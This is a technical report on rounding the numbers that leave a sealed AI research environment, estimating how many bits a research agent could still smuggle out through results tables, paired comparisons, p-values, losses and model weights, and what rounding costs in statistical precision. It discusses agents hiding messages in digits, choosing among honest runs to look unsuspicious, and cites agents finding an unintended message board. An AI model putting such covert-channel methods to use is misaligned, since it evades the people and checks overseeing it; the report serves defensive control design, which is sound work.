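# Rounding reported numbers to limit covert channels: how much can still pass, and what it costs the statistics

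## Why round the numbers that leave a sealed research system?

Output rounding is a security measure for computing environments in which an AI agent does research without a connection to the outside world. The agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes code, trains and tests other models, and tabulates the results. Its developers may seal the environment so that only those tables can leave. A gateway, which is a trusted step outside the agent's control, checks every number and rounds it before release, so an accuracy of 70.3417 percent goes out as 70 percent. Rounding is meant to limit covert channels, which are ways of passing information through something that nobody meant to carry it. Without rounding, the last few digits of the results could carry a password from inside the environment, or a signal to act, to a person or a second AI agent who receives the table and knows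 how to read them.

Agents now do enough research for this to matter in practice. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August 2026, and the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. *RSI-Opt* (2026) describes a small example of a sealed system, in which agents work on model training. The shell where the agent issues commands has no network access, and the system hides other runs, data and task scripts. However, the system's "meta-agents" can read the scores and change notes from other branches of the project's archive. An audit of 18,895 tool calls by the agents inside the runs found no direct reads of forbidden material, though the paper adds that its counts are no guarantee about information flow. A scan for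 forbidden file paths, for example, would miss a message in the digits of a permitted score.

Checking the numbers for anything suspicious is also a weak safeguard. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls, had it produce plain sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. In a related test, the researchers removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but a badly behaved teacher still passed on some of its bad behaviour. The student had to start from the same model as the teacher, or a closely matched one, and it had to train on the numbers. Just showing them to a model had no effect. A table of 40 accuracies is also very different from a training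 set. But the filtering failed even though the researchers knew what they were looking for, which is a reason to limit how much information the numbers can carry instead of trying to judge what they mean.

### Lampson's bill

The problem is much older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. The customer can stop the service from opening files it should not read. Stopping it from leaking the data to the service's owner, which Lampson called the confinement problem, is harder because a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves no sign.

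One of Lampson's examples is the bill. The owner must receive a copy of it, so the service can encode some of the customer's data in the amount. Lampson wrote that if the customer restricts the form that bills may take, the leak shrinks to "a few bits or tens of bits". Eliminating it requires what he called masking, in which the caller, not the confined program, determines everything that goes into the channel. Here, that means the customer writes the bill. Lampson pointed out that industry already works this way, though he admitted that the idea seems absurd at first sight. A vendor publishes its prices, the customer calculates the sum and sends a purchase order, and the vendor can only accept or refuse it.

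A laboratory can mask a results table only in part. The gateway can recompute each accuracy from the tested model's saved answers, so the agent cannot enter a number of its own choosing. But nobody outside can specify the result in advance, because an experiment whose outcome the caller could dictate would not be worth running. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes the same problem for the bill. If the customer cannot rerun the billing routine and can judge only whether the amount is roughly plausible, masking is impossible and the only guarantee left is an upper limit on leakage, equal to the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages. Lampson noted that a customer willing to accept some leakage can take the less demanding option of bounding the channel's capacity, as rounding does for reported numbers.

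Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places, such as files, that the service can write to and an outsider can read. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents found such a channel, a message board, although their developer meant to keep them isolated from one another. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry information out. Covert channels, in Lampson's narrow sense, are not meant for communication. His example is the load that a program puts on a shared computer, which another program can observe.

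Under that scheme, a results table is a legitimate channel that an agent may use covertly. The term "covert channel" is now used more loosely. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, counts an agent's choice between several acceptable summaries as a covert channel, and this report uses the term in that wider sense from here on. The design is meant to narrow such channels until they are hard to exploit and easy to monitor, not to eliminate them. One of its measures is to force sensitive outputs into fixed templates and lists of permitted values, the same approach as Lampson's restriction on the form of bills.

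Unlike most other defences, a ceiling of this kind holds however clever the agent becomes, so a gateway limited to 100 different values never lets through more than 100. Ajeya Cotra, one of the July investigators, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that concentrating solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle", since the agents will be far more capable in six months. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the ceiling holds, but objects that a clever sender can use even one bit to reveal the most damaging fact available, so the acceptable size of a leak needs its own argument.

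### Bits, digits and rounding units

This report measures information in bits, the unit used in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). A switch with two stable positions stores one bit, and N switches have 2^N joint positions and store N bits. Picking one of M equally likely values therefore conveys log₂ M bits, so a yes or no conveys one bit and one of 32 symbols conveys five.

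A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, regardless of how much anyone sends. In Shannon's simplest case, a teletype with 32 symbols can carry five bits per symbol. A gateway's capacity similarly depends on how many different tables it would let out. Residual capacity is the largest number of bits that can still pass through the reported numbers after rounding.

Entropy measures something else, the average number of bits needed to say which value occurred, given how likely each value was. If the values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

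H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Two of Shannon's artificial languages show the difference. In one, five letters are equally likely, and the entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits per letter. In the other, the same letters have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 2.12 bits because the next letter is easier to guess. Telegraphers used the same fact when they gave E, the most common English letter, the shortest signal, a single dot. Honest experimental results are also unevenly distributed, since they cluster around the experiment's average result. An agent trying to send a message need not follow that distribution, so a security limit has to start from capacity.

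Decimal places are the digits after the decimal point, whereas significant digits are all the digits except leading zeros and some trailing zeros. Cole (2015), in *Too many digits*, compares two published birth weights, 3465.31 grams and 3.05 kilograms. Both have two decimal places, but the first has six significant digits and the second has three. The precision allowed by a rule about decimal places therefore depends on the unit of measurement. Under a rule of two significant digits, precision depends on the size of the number, so percentages below 10 move in steps of 0.1 and percentages above 10 in steps of 1.

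It is simpler for a gateway to fix the spacing between the values that may appear in the report. This spacing is called the rounding unit, written Δ. If Δ is 1 percentage point, the permitted accuracies are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100 percent. Each permitted value has a rounding interval, the range of unrounded values that round to it. If halves round up, the interval for 70 percent runs from 69.5 to just under 70.5.

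Computers supply far more digits than this. The usual format for a number with a fractional part takes up 64 bits: one for the sign, 11 for the scale and 52 for the digits. Indiana University's *Other IEEE Floating Point Notes* gives its precision as 15 to 17 significant decimal digits. The figure is a range because any decimal number of up to 15 digits survives conversion into the format and back, but a stored number may need 17 digits when written out for a computer to recover it exactly.

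Hardly any experiment can justify reporting so many digits. In *How many of the digits in a mean of 12.3456789012 are worth reporting?*, Clymo (2019) simulated 8,000 results scattered around a true mean of 39.615 with a standard error of 1.33, which is the typical distance between a result and the value it estimates. The tens digit was always 3 or 4, and the units digit bunched around 9. In the first decimal place, each of the ten digits appeared between 751 and 851 times, close to the 800 expected from an even split, and later places showed no pattern. Clymo calls such digits "random junk". One exception he gives is the frequency of light from a single trapped strontium ion, which physicists measured as 444,779,044,095,484.6 hertz with a standard error of 1.5 hertz. Tests of language models are far less precise.

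Surplus digits are a convenient place to hide a message because readers expect no pattern in them and rarely object to them. *Missing the point* compared the percentages in journal articles with guidelines on decimal places and found that only about half complied. The most common fault was too many decimals. According to the paper, this probably overstates the problem, because the guidelines allow reasonable exceptions. Even so, a table with surplus digits would not look odd to most people who read research.

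A decimal digit has ten possible values and can hold log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so each digit the gateway rounds away lowers the ceiling on what the number can carry by that amount. Rounding Clymo's 12.3456789012 to 12 removes ten digits, which can hold about 33 bits, and the reader loses almost nothing if the standard error is 1 or more.

### An example with 40 configurations

Suppose an agent trains 40 configurations of a model, which differ in settings such as the length of training, and tests each on the same 1,000 questions. The accuracies all come out near 70 percent. The sampling error, written σ, is the standard deviation that a result would show if someone repeated the experiment with fresh data or fresh seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices). For a summary such as an accuracy, σ is the standard error. If each question is an independent trial with a 70 percent chance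 of success, then

σ = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000) = 0.0145,

or 1.45 percentage points. With new questions of the same kind, about two thirds of repeats would land between 68.55 and 71.45 percent. The difference between 70.3 and 70.4 percent is a single question.

As 64-bit numbers, the 40 accuracies take up 2,560 bits, enough for 320 characters of plain text. A model can answer anywhere from 0 to 1,000 questions correctly, so a true accuracy has only 1,001 possible values, which take just under 10 bits to encode. A gateway that accepts only whole thousandths therefore lowers the ceiling for the table to about 399 bits before it rounds anything. Other columns, such as average prediction error, aren't limited to a fixed set of values like this, so they depend entirely on rounding. Setting Δ to 1 percentage point leaves 101 possible values for each accuracy and lowers the ceiling to about 266 bits,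 with a rounding unit still smaller than the standard error.

That ceiling assumes the agent can put any figure from 0 to 100 in any row. A gateway that recomputes the accuracies removes some of this freedom, because the agent would have to spoil a good model to make it score 12 percent. A configuration that scores 70.4 percent goes out as 70, but the agent may still be able to get 71 into the table by training it slightly longer, or by running it several times and submitting only one run. Both figures would be genuine results, correctly rounded. How much still passes depends on how far the agent can move a result relative to the rounding unit.

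## How many significant digits does a result need?

Rounding limits what the agent can send, but it also makes every reported result a little less accurate. The loss of accuracy depends on how large the rounding unit is relative to the sampling error.

### The cost of rounding

The rounding error e is the reported value minus the unrounded one, and it lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If the unrounded value is equally likely to fall anywhere in its rounding interval, the average of e is zero. Its variance, the average of e², is

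(1/Δ) ∫ e² de = Δ²/12,

with the integral running from −Δ/2 to Δ/2. JCGM (2008), the international committee behind the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, gives the same result in another form: an even spread of half-width a has variance a²/3, and here a is Δ/2.

If the rounding error is unrelated to the sampling error, the two variances add. The reported number then has variance σ² + Δ²/12 instead of σ², a relative loss of

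Δ²/(12σ²).

Both assumptions hold closely while Δ is no more than about twice σ, and they fail for much coarser rounding.

| Rounding unit | Added variance | Increase in standard error | Same effect as discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ/2 | 2% | 1% | 2% of the questions |
| σ | 8% | 4% | 8% of the questions |
| 2σ | 33% | 15% | 25% of the questions |

In the example with 40 configurations, σ is 1.45 percentage points. Rounding to the nearest point adds 4 percent to the variance, as if the agent had tested each model on 962 questions instead of 1,000. Rounding to the nearest 2 points adds 16 percent, as if it had used 863 questions.

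As rounding gets coarser, the maximum number of bits the table can carry falls much more slowly than the statistical loss rises. Going from tenths of a point to whole points removes about 130 bits from the 40 numbers, with a loss of 4 percent. Going from 1 point to 2 removes only about 40 more bits, with a further loss of 12 percent. In general, doubling Δ removes roughly one bit from each number and quadruples the loss. A rounding unit between σ/2 and σ is therefore a sensible starting point, and anything much coarser needs a strong security reason.

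### Published rules

Scientists had rules for how many digits to report long before anyone considered rounding as a defence against AI agents. The formula gives the accuracy lost under each rule.

JCGM advises that two significant digits are usually enough for a standard uncertainty, its term for σ, and that the result should be rounded to match. In one of its examples, a resistance of 10.05762 ohms with a standard uncertainty of 0.027 ohms is rounded to 10.058 ohms. The rounding unit is 0.001 ohms, or one twenty-seventh of σ, so rounding adds about 0.01 percent to the variance. With two digits, σ is always at least ten rounding units, so rounding adds at most about 0.08 percent. The US standards agency, NIST (2019), bases its rounding on the first two digits of the expanded uncertainty, which is σ times a factor, typically 2 or 3. With a factor of 2, σ can be as small as five rounding units,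 and rounding can add as much as 0.3 percent to the variance.

The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements in particle physics, rounds results according to the first three digits of the error. Under the rule in its *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the group keeps two digits of the error if those three lie between 100 and 354, and one digit if they lie between 355 and 949. From 950 to 999, it rounds the error up to 1,000 and keeps two digits. The result takes the same precision as the error, so 0.827 ± 0.119 becomes 0.83 ± 0.12, while 0.827 ± 0.367 becomes 0.8 ± 0.4. The largest loss, 0.7 percent, occurs at 355. If the group always kept one digit, an error of 100 would equal the rounding unit and the loss would be 8 percent.

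All three rules would leave the accuracies in the example at one decimal place. A score out of 1,000 is already a multiple of 0.1 points, so rounding would remove no bits from the table.

Cole, writing for medical researchers, recommends fewer digits. A mean should have enough decimal places to show its standard error to one significant digit, or the standard deviation of the data to two. When the standard error shows only one significant digit, σ can be as small as one rounding unit, so the loss can reach 8 percent. For percentages, Cole recommends whole numbers, with one decimal place below 10 percent and sometimes above 90. In the example, both rules round to 1 point.

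| Rule | Largest addition to the variance | Rounding unit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| JCGM: two digits of standard uncertainty | 0.08% | 0.1 points |
| NIST: two digits of expanded uncertainty | 0.3% | 0.1 points |
| PDG: one or two digits of the error | 0.7% | 0.1 points |
| Cole: one digit of standard error | 8% | 1 point |
| Cole: whole percentages | no fixed limit | 1 point |

Cole also suggests an alternative for tables that compare groups, in which the number of decimal places depends on the range of the percentages. Percentages that span 10 points or more get whole numbers, those that span less than 1 point get two decimal places, and the rest get one. This is a poor rule for a gateway because it would restore the tenths even for 40 equally good models, whose scores would spread over several points by chance alone.

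Published work sometimes reports results with too little precision, though too much is more common. *Missing the point* found too few decimals in 12 percent of the percentages it checked and too many in 33 percent.

Ratios need a separate rule because an error of 0.05 matters a lot for a ratio of 0.10 but hardly at all for a ratio of 10. Under Cole's "rule of four", a ratio keeps two significant digits if its first non-zero digit is 4 or more, and three otherwise. Thus 0.76, 1.05, 4.2 and 11.3 all follow the rule. According to the limbic, a medical news site, this keeps the rounding error below 1.3 percent for every ratio. The worst case is just above 0.40, where the rounding unit of 0.01 is 2.5 percent of the value. Even there, the formula gives a loss below 1 percent if the ratio's standard error is at least 8 percent of its value.

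Many ratios are far less certain than that. One of Cole's examples is an odds ratio of 22.68 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7.51 to 73.67. He suggests reporting 23, but even rounding to 20 would add only about 5 percent to the variance on a logarithmic scale, the usual scale for such ratios. The rule works less well near 1. Efird (2024), in *Epidemiology of Rounding Error*, points out that interval limits of 0.9973 and 1.0042 both round to 1.

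### Error bars for AI evaluations

A gateway needs σ to apply the formula, but AI developers often don't report it. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, says that researchers have largely treated scores as exact measurements and published them without error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score, along with the number of questions.

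Miller's sample tables, which use invented scores, report scores to one decimal place for tests of very different sizes. The standard error is 0.7 points on MATH, which has 5,000 mathematics questions, and 3.2 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. Rounding to whole percentages would add about 17 percent to the variance on MATH but less than 1 percent on HumanEval. A gateway that applies one rule to all percentages will therefore either make scores on large tests noticeably less precise or let through useless digits from small ones.

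Printing a standard error also sends one more number out of the environment. If questions are marked only right or wrong, the gateway can omit it, because the reader can calculate it from the score and the number of questions. A score of 70 percent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.45 points, whether the unrounded score was 69.6 or 70.4.

That calculation assumes independent questions. If several questions concern the same passage of text, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, so the test provides less information than the same number of independent questions would. For the DROP reading test, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points with the simple formula and 1.34 points after allowing for questions that share a passage. Rounding to whole points seems to add 43 percent to the variance if σ is 0.44, but only 5 percent if σ is 1.34.

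Reported standard errors often seem to be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60 percent too small. A gateway that relied on them would overestimate the damage from rounding by a factor of roughly three to six and release digits that nobody needs.

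### Results that need more digits

Some results are much more precise than a single accuracy. The most important for AI research is the difference between two models that answer the same questions. Both tend to fail the hard ones, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

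where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the models' results on individual questions. In Miller's MATH example, both standard errors are 0.7 points and r is 0.5. The difference then has a standard error of 0.7 points, against 1.0 if the models had answered separate sets of questions.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the error further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a single HumanEval score at 50 percent accuracy, and 1 to 2 points for a comparison that uses both pairing and averaging. More precise experiments therefore need finer rounding. Halving a result's variance doubles the proportion by which a given rounding unit increases it.

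Suppose a developer wants to know whether configuration B is better than configuration A, and doesn't care whether they score near 70 or near 80 percent. A scores 70.4 and B scores 72.0. They disagree on 40 of the 1,000 questions, with B alone right on 28 and A alone right on 12. Each question contributes 1, 0 or −1 to the difference, so its standard error is

√[(0.040 − 0.016²) / 1,000] = 0.0063,

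or 0.63 points. The difference of 1.6 points is about 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that B is better.

Rounded to whole points, the scores are 70 and 72, and the difference looks like 2. Scores of 70.5 and 72.1 also differ by 1.6 points, but they would have been rounded to 71 and 72. The difference would then have looked like 1 point, or 1.6 standard errors, and the developer might have dismissed it. Subtracting two rounded scores combines two rounding errors, so rounding to the nearest Δ adds a variance of 2 × Δ²/12. Here Δ is 1 point, and the added variance is 42 percent of the difference's sampling variance.

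The gateway can avoid this by subtracting first and rounding once.

| What goes out | Rounding unit | Added variance | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 1 point | 42% | 13.3 bits |
| Both scores | 0.5 points | 10% | 15.3 bits |
| Both scores | 0.1 points | 0.4% | 19.9 bits |
| Difference only | 1 point | 21% | 7.7 bits |
| Difference only | 0.5 points | 5% | 8.6 bits |

Rounding the two scores to half points gives 70.5 and 72.0, which takes six digits and adds 10 percent to the variance. Rounding only their difference gives 1.5, which takes two digits and adds 5 percent. These ceilings allow for any score from 0 to 100 and any difference from −100 to 100. Two versions of the same model will rarely be more than 10 points apart, so the gateway could report anything larger as "10 or more". That would leave 41 possible values, or 5.4 bits.

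The saving is smaller for a whole table. If the developer compares 39 configurations with one baseline, 39 differences still have to leave the environment, so most of the saving comes from their narrower range. With the 10-point limit, the differences can carry at most about 209 bits, compared with 266 for 40 scores in whole points, and the comparisons are more precise.

Rounded results can also cause errors when someone uses them in another calculation. Efird gives an invented example in which a foundation will switch to a new cancer-screening kit if one hazard ratio, a comparison of death rates, is at least 1.5 times another. The foundation gets 1.45 from the rounded ratios, 1.6 and 1.1, and keeps the old kit. It would get 1.53 from the full values, 1.644 and 1.077, and switch. Using the full values also lowers the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there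 were no real difference, from 0.020 to 0.009.

According to the formula, rounding added only about 4 percent to the variance of the comparison in this example. It changed the decision because the result was close to the threshold, with a confidence interval from 1.11 to 2.09. Repeating the trial could easily have changed the decision too.

Efird and Cole disagree about whether authors should keep extra digits for meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies. In Efird's example of eight studies with two-decimal results, the total rounding discrepancy was about three times his suggested limit. Cole expects rounding to matter little because studies usually differ from one another by much more than the rounding error. Cole has the better argument, since Efird's limit doesn't depend on how precise the studies are. Pooling also shrinks independent sampling and rounding errors at the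 same rate, so it doesn't increase the relative loss from rounding.

For calculations the developer can plan in advance, Cole and NIST recommend rounding only at the end. In a sealed environment, the gateway would calculate the final quantity from unrounded values and release only that.

For very small p-values, a wide range matters more than many digits. Rounding to three decimal places would turn 0.000004 into 0.000. Cole's rule is to round up to one significant digit and write anything below 0.001 as "<0.001", which allows at most 29 values, or just under 5 bits. Extending the scale down to one in a billion, for studies that test thousands of hypotheses at once, brings the total to 83 values, or 6.4 bits. A second digit would add nothing useful, because p-values vary widely when a study is repeated. For example, a p-value of 0.003 means the result is about three standard errors from zero.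 If a repeat came out one standard error higher or lower, the p-value would be about 0.00007 or 0.05.

Training losses need more digits than any other ordinary result. The loss is a model's average prediction error, and developers fit curves to the losses of small models to predict how a larger one will perform. Because each loss is averaged over a lot of text, σ can be tiny. Suppose the losses are near 2 and σ between seeds is 0.002. Rounding to 0.001, which keeps four significant digits, adds 2 percent to the variance. Rounding to 0.01 would make Δ five times σ, and runs with real differences would often round to the same number.

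A curve with 1,000 four-digit losses can carry up to about 13,000 bits. If the gateway fits the curve inside the environment and releases three parameters with three digits each, the maximum falls to about 30 bits, but nobody outside can then check how well the fitted curve matches the losses.

### Model weights

Model weights, the numbers a network learns during training, are the extreme case. A network has millions of them, and most of their digits have no measurable effect on its accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, trained three networks to sort 15,356 malicious programs into ten families. They then replaced the lowest-order bits of the 32-bit weights with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, starting with one bit per weight and retesting the network as they replaced more.

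All three networks could lose at least 20 bits per weight with little effect on accuracy. The largest was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 176 million weights. It could lose 24 bits from each, which amounts to 4.2 billion bits, or 527 megabytes. (The paper gives 3.92 gigabytes, but its arithmetic counts bits as bytes.)

In *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023) extended the test to ten models on the same data and counted how many bits per weight they could overwrite before accuracy fell by 1 percent. In a follow-up, *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, Mei and Stamp (2025) used nine networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. To save electricity, they set the low-order bits to zero instead of hiding text in them, which is closer to what a gateway would do. They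 stopped when accuracy fell by more than 1 percent.

| Bits removed, out of 32 | Agrawal and colleagues, malicious programs | Mei and Stamp, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | none | ResNet101, DenseNet121 |
| 19 | multilayer perceptron | ResNet18, ResNet34, ResNet50, ConvNeXt |
| 20 | convolutional network, DenseNet121, Xception, ACGAN | InceptionV3, VGG16 |
| 21 | VGG16 | none |
| 22 | logistic regression | none |
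| 24 | LSTM | AlexNet |
| 25 | InceptionV3 | none |
| 27 | support vector machine | none |

Logistic regression and the support vector machine are older statistical methods, and the rest are neural networks. For the four networks that Agrawal and colleagues reused from earlier image-recognition work, the table counts only the retrained weights. The older layers of InceptionV3 were more sensitive and could lose only 14 bits per weight. The exact counts in the follow-up deserve some caution because Mei and Stamp give two different starting accuracies for several networks, such as 60.6 and 51.1 percent for AlexNet.

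A 32-bit number normally has 23 bits for its digits. Removing 19 leaves four, which give between one and two decimal digits of precision. Even the sensitive layers of InceptionV3 needed only about three decimal digits. Agrawal and colleagues therefore suggest storing weights in 16 bits, or in eight for some models. The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and none is a large language model, so the counts may not apply to the systems a research agent would train.

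Rounding still can't make weights safe to release through a gateway meant to limit leaks to a few hundred bits. The version of VGG16 that Mei and Stamp used has 138 million weights. Even after losing 20 bits each, they could carry 1.7 billion bits, compared with 266 for the table of 40 accuracies.

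## How many bits still pass through one rounded number?

The 266 bits for the table of 40 accuracies is a worst case, because it assumes the agent can write any whole percentage in any row. An agent that wants its table to look honest can send fewer bits, since honest accuracies cluster around an average. The two cases have different formulas for residual capacity, but both formulas assume that the agent sets the reported figures directly, which gives it more control than if it could only choose among honest runs.

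### Any value in an accepted range

Suppose the gateway accepts every permitted value in a range of width R, including both ends. There are R/Δ + 1 such values, so one number can carry at most

log₂(R/Δ + 1) bits.

An accuracy reported in whole points from 0 to 100 percent has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008) proved a general version of this result in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*. In their model, a sender's messages must pass a checker. If nothing distorts the messages, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of messages the checker accepts. The proof assumes that the sender knows the checker's rule, which makes the result a worst case. A gateway's designer should assume the same, because an agent that submits many tables may be able to learn the rule from the ones that come back.

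Narrowing the range lowers the ceiling without making the results less accurate. If scores are expected to fall between 60 and 80 percent, the gateway can hold any score outside that range for a person to review. That leaves 21 whole percentages, so each score can carry at most 4.39 bits, and the ceiling for the table falls from 266 bits to 176. Doubling the rounding unit to 2 points instead would lower it only to 227. But if the recipient can see that the gateway held a row back, the missing row counts as a 22nd value.

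Checks on the table as a whole limit the channel much less. In one of Harmsen and Pearlman's examples, a checker rejects a string of ones and zeros if more than half of the digits are ones. When the number of digits is odd, this rules out exactly half of all strings, so the sender can convey one bit less, however long the string is. Similarly, a gateway that rejected every table with an average accuracy above 50 percent would rule out about half of the possible tables and lower the ceiling from 266 bits to 265.

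Harmsen and Pearlman also showed that adding a second checker never raises the capacity, as long as nothing alters the messages between the two. If something does, the capacity can rise. In their example, one checker rejects signals with a positive average and the other rejects those with a negative average, so together they block nearly everything. If a step between them reversed every sign, the second checker would let through everything the first accepted. Rounding also alters the numbers, so a gateway's designer should count the values that can appear in the released table after all the checks and rounding.

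### Scores on a finite test

A score on n questions, each marked right or wrong, can take only n + 1 values, so printing it with more decimals doesn't increase its capacity. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, 115 correct answers give 70.1 percent and 116 give 70.7 percent, so no model can score 70.4 percent.

| Questions | Possible scores | Bits, unrounded | Bits at 0.1 point | Bits at 1 point |
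|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31 | 4.95 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| 164 | 165 | 7.37 | 7.37 | 6.66 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 9.97 | 9.97 | 6.66 |
| 5,000 | 5,001 | 12.29 | 9.97 | 6.66 |

Rounding to whole percentages removes 3.3 bits from a score on 1,000 questions and only 0.7 bits from a HumanEval score. It removes nothing from a score on 30 questions, because neighbouring scores are 3.3 percentage points apart, so all 31 possible scores remain distinct.

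These limits hold only if the gateway enforces them, either by recomputing the score or by rejecting any figure that doesn't match a whole number of correct answers. Otherwise, an agent could write 70.3417 and hide data in the extra digits. The number of possible values also grows when the marking scheme gives partial credit or the reported figure combines several scores. For example, the average of five runs on 1,000 questions can take 5,001 values, and the difference between two models' scores can take 2,001.

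### Values that must look honest

If an agent used all 101 whole percentages equally often, anyone who compared its tables with those of honest agents would soon notice. The theory of steganography, the practice of hiding a message so that nobody suspects there is one, gives the capacity that remains when the reported values have to look like an honest agent's.

The theory needs a measure of how far the sender's values depart from honest ones. Cachin proposed the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

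D = Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/Q(x)],

where P(x) is the probability of the value x in an honest report and Q(x) is its probability when the sender is hiding a message. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Cachin called a scheme perfectly secure in that case, and proposed a weaker standard in which D stays below some small number ε. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, point out that under the strict standard no statistical test can reliably detect the message, even with unlimited computing power.

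The weaker standard still limits detection. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, cites Cachin for a constraint on the checker's two error rates, the share of honest reports it flags and the share of hidden messages it misses. Under this constraint, a checker that never flags an honest report misses at least 2^−D of the hidden messages, where D is the divergence in bits. If D is 0.1 bits, it misses at least 93 percent. But divergences add up over independent numbers, so 40 numbers with 0.1 bits each have a total of 4 bits, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 6 percent.

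A third definition of Cachin's counts a scheme as perfectly secure if the average divergence per number tends to zero. Wang and Moulin criticise this definition because the total divergence can still grow without limit in a long series, and the checker's error rate then falls towards zero.

Wang and Moulin show that when the sender is free to choose each value and the checker only observes, the capacity under perfect security equals the entropy of the honest distribution. Perfect security means that the reported values have exactly the same probabilities as honest ones, and therefore the same entropy. A value can't convey more information than its entropy, so the capacity can't be higher. They also prove that a sender that shares a secret key with the recipient can get as close to this limit as it likes over a long series.

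### The entropy of a rounded result

To find the entropy of a rounded result, start with the unrounded one. Let f(x) be its probability density. If Δ is small, f hardly changes within a rounding interval, so the probability of the permitted value xᵢ is about f(xᵢ)Δ. Putting this into the formula for entropy gives

H ≈ −Σ f(xᵢ)Δ log₂[f(xᵢ)Δ] = −Σ f(xᵢ)Δ log₂ f(xᵢ) − log₂ Δ.

The last term has no sum in front of it because the probabilities add up to 1. As Δ shrinks, the remaining sum approaches an integral,

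h = −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx,

which is the differential entropy of the unrounded result. Therefore H ≈ h − log₂ Δ. According to *Entropic Compressibility of Lévy Processes* (2020), Alfréd Rényi began the study of this relationship.

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ,

−log₂ f(x) = log₂(σ√(2π)) + (x − μ)²/(2σ²) × log₂ e,

where μ is the mean. The average of (x − μ)² is σ², so the second term averages ½ log₂ e and h = log₂(σ√(2πe)). The entropy of the rounded result is then

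H ≈ log₂(σ√(2πe)/Δ) = log₂(4.13σ/Δ).

In the example, σ is 1.45 points. When Δ is 1 point, H is log₂ 5.99, or 2.58 bits, about as much information as a choice among six equally likely values. The table below gives the maximum number of bits for all 40 accuracies under each level of control.

| Rounding unit | Any value from 0 to 100 | Any value from 60 to 80 | Honest distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
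| 0.1 points | 399 | 306 | 236 |
| 1 point | 266 | 176 | 103 |
| 2 points | 227 | 138 | 63 |

Results that don't follow a normal distribution have a similar limit. Rioul (2021), in *Variations on a Theme by Massey*, discusses a bound that James Massey found in the 1970s for any variable with evenly spaced values. If the reported values have standard deviation s, then

H < ½ log₂[2πe(s²/Δ² + 1/12)].

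Rioul sharpened the bound by replacing the 1/12 with a separate term that shrinks exponentially as s/Δ grows. The whole percentages in the example have a variance of about 2.18, with 2.10 from sampling and 0.08 from rounding. The sharper bound limits each accuracy to 2.61 bits, whatever the shape of the distribution, so the normal formula is close to the worst case.

The limit of 103 bits depends on what the checker knows. It applies if every configuration has a true accuracy of 70 percent and only sampling error separates the scores. If the configurations differ in true accuracy, and the checker can't predict which are better but expects the scores to have a standard deviation of 5 points, the limit rises to 4.37 bits per accuracy, or 175 bits for the table. The agent could send only slightly more by using all the values from 60 to 80 equally often.

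Correlation between the rows, by contrast, lowers the limit. All 40 configurations answer the same questions, so a hard set of questions lowers all the scores together, and a table without that pattern would look suspicious. *A Theoretical Framework for Rate-Distortion Limits in Learned Image Compression* (2026) shows that, for two normal variables, treating correlated values as independent overstates the information they carry. If the correlation between every pair of scores is 0.5, the value in Miller's MATH example, the limit at 1 point falls from 103 bits to about 86.

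Wang and Moulin also consider a sender who starts from an honest value and can change it only slightly. The capacity is then the largest entropy the reported value can have given the honest one. If the honest values are fair coin flips and the sender may change 10 percent of them, the sender can transmit 0.47 bits per flip, nearly half of the full capacity.

Suppose the root-mean-square change to the 40 accuracies is at most half a point, which would allow a 1-point change in every fourth row. The changes are whole numbers of points, so Rioul's bound applies and gives at most 1.07 bits per accuracy, or 43 bits for the table. If results are reported in tenths of a point, the bound under the same tolerance is 4.37 bits per accuracy, or 175 for the table. A half-point tolerance can therefore let the agent send many more bits when the rounding unit is small.

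### When the sender knows the honest distribution only roughly

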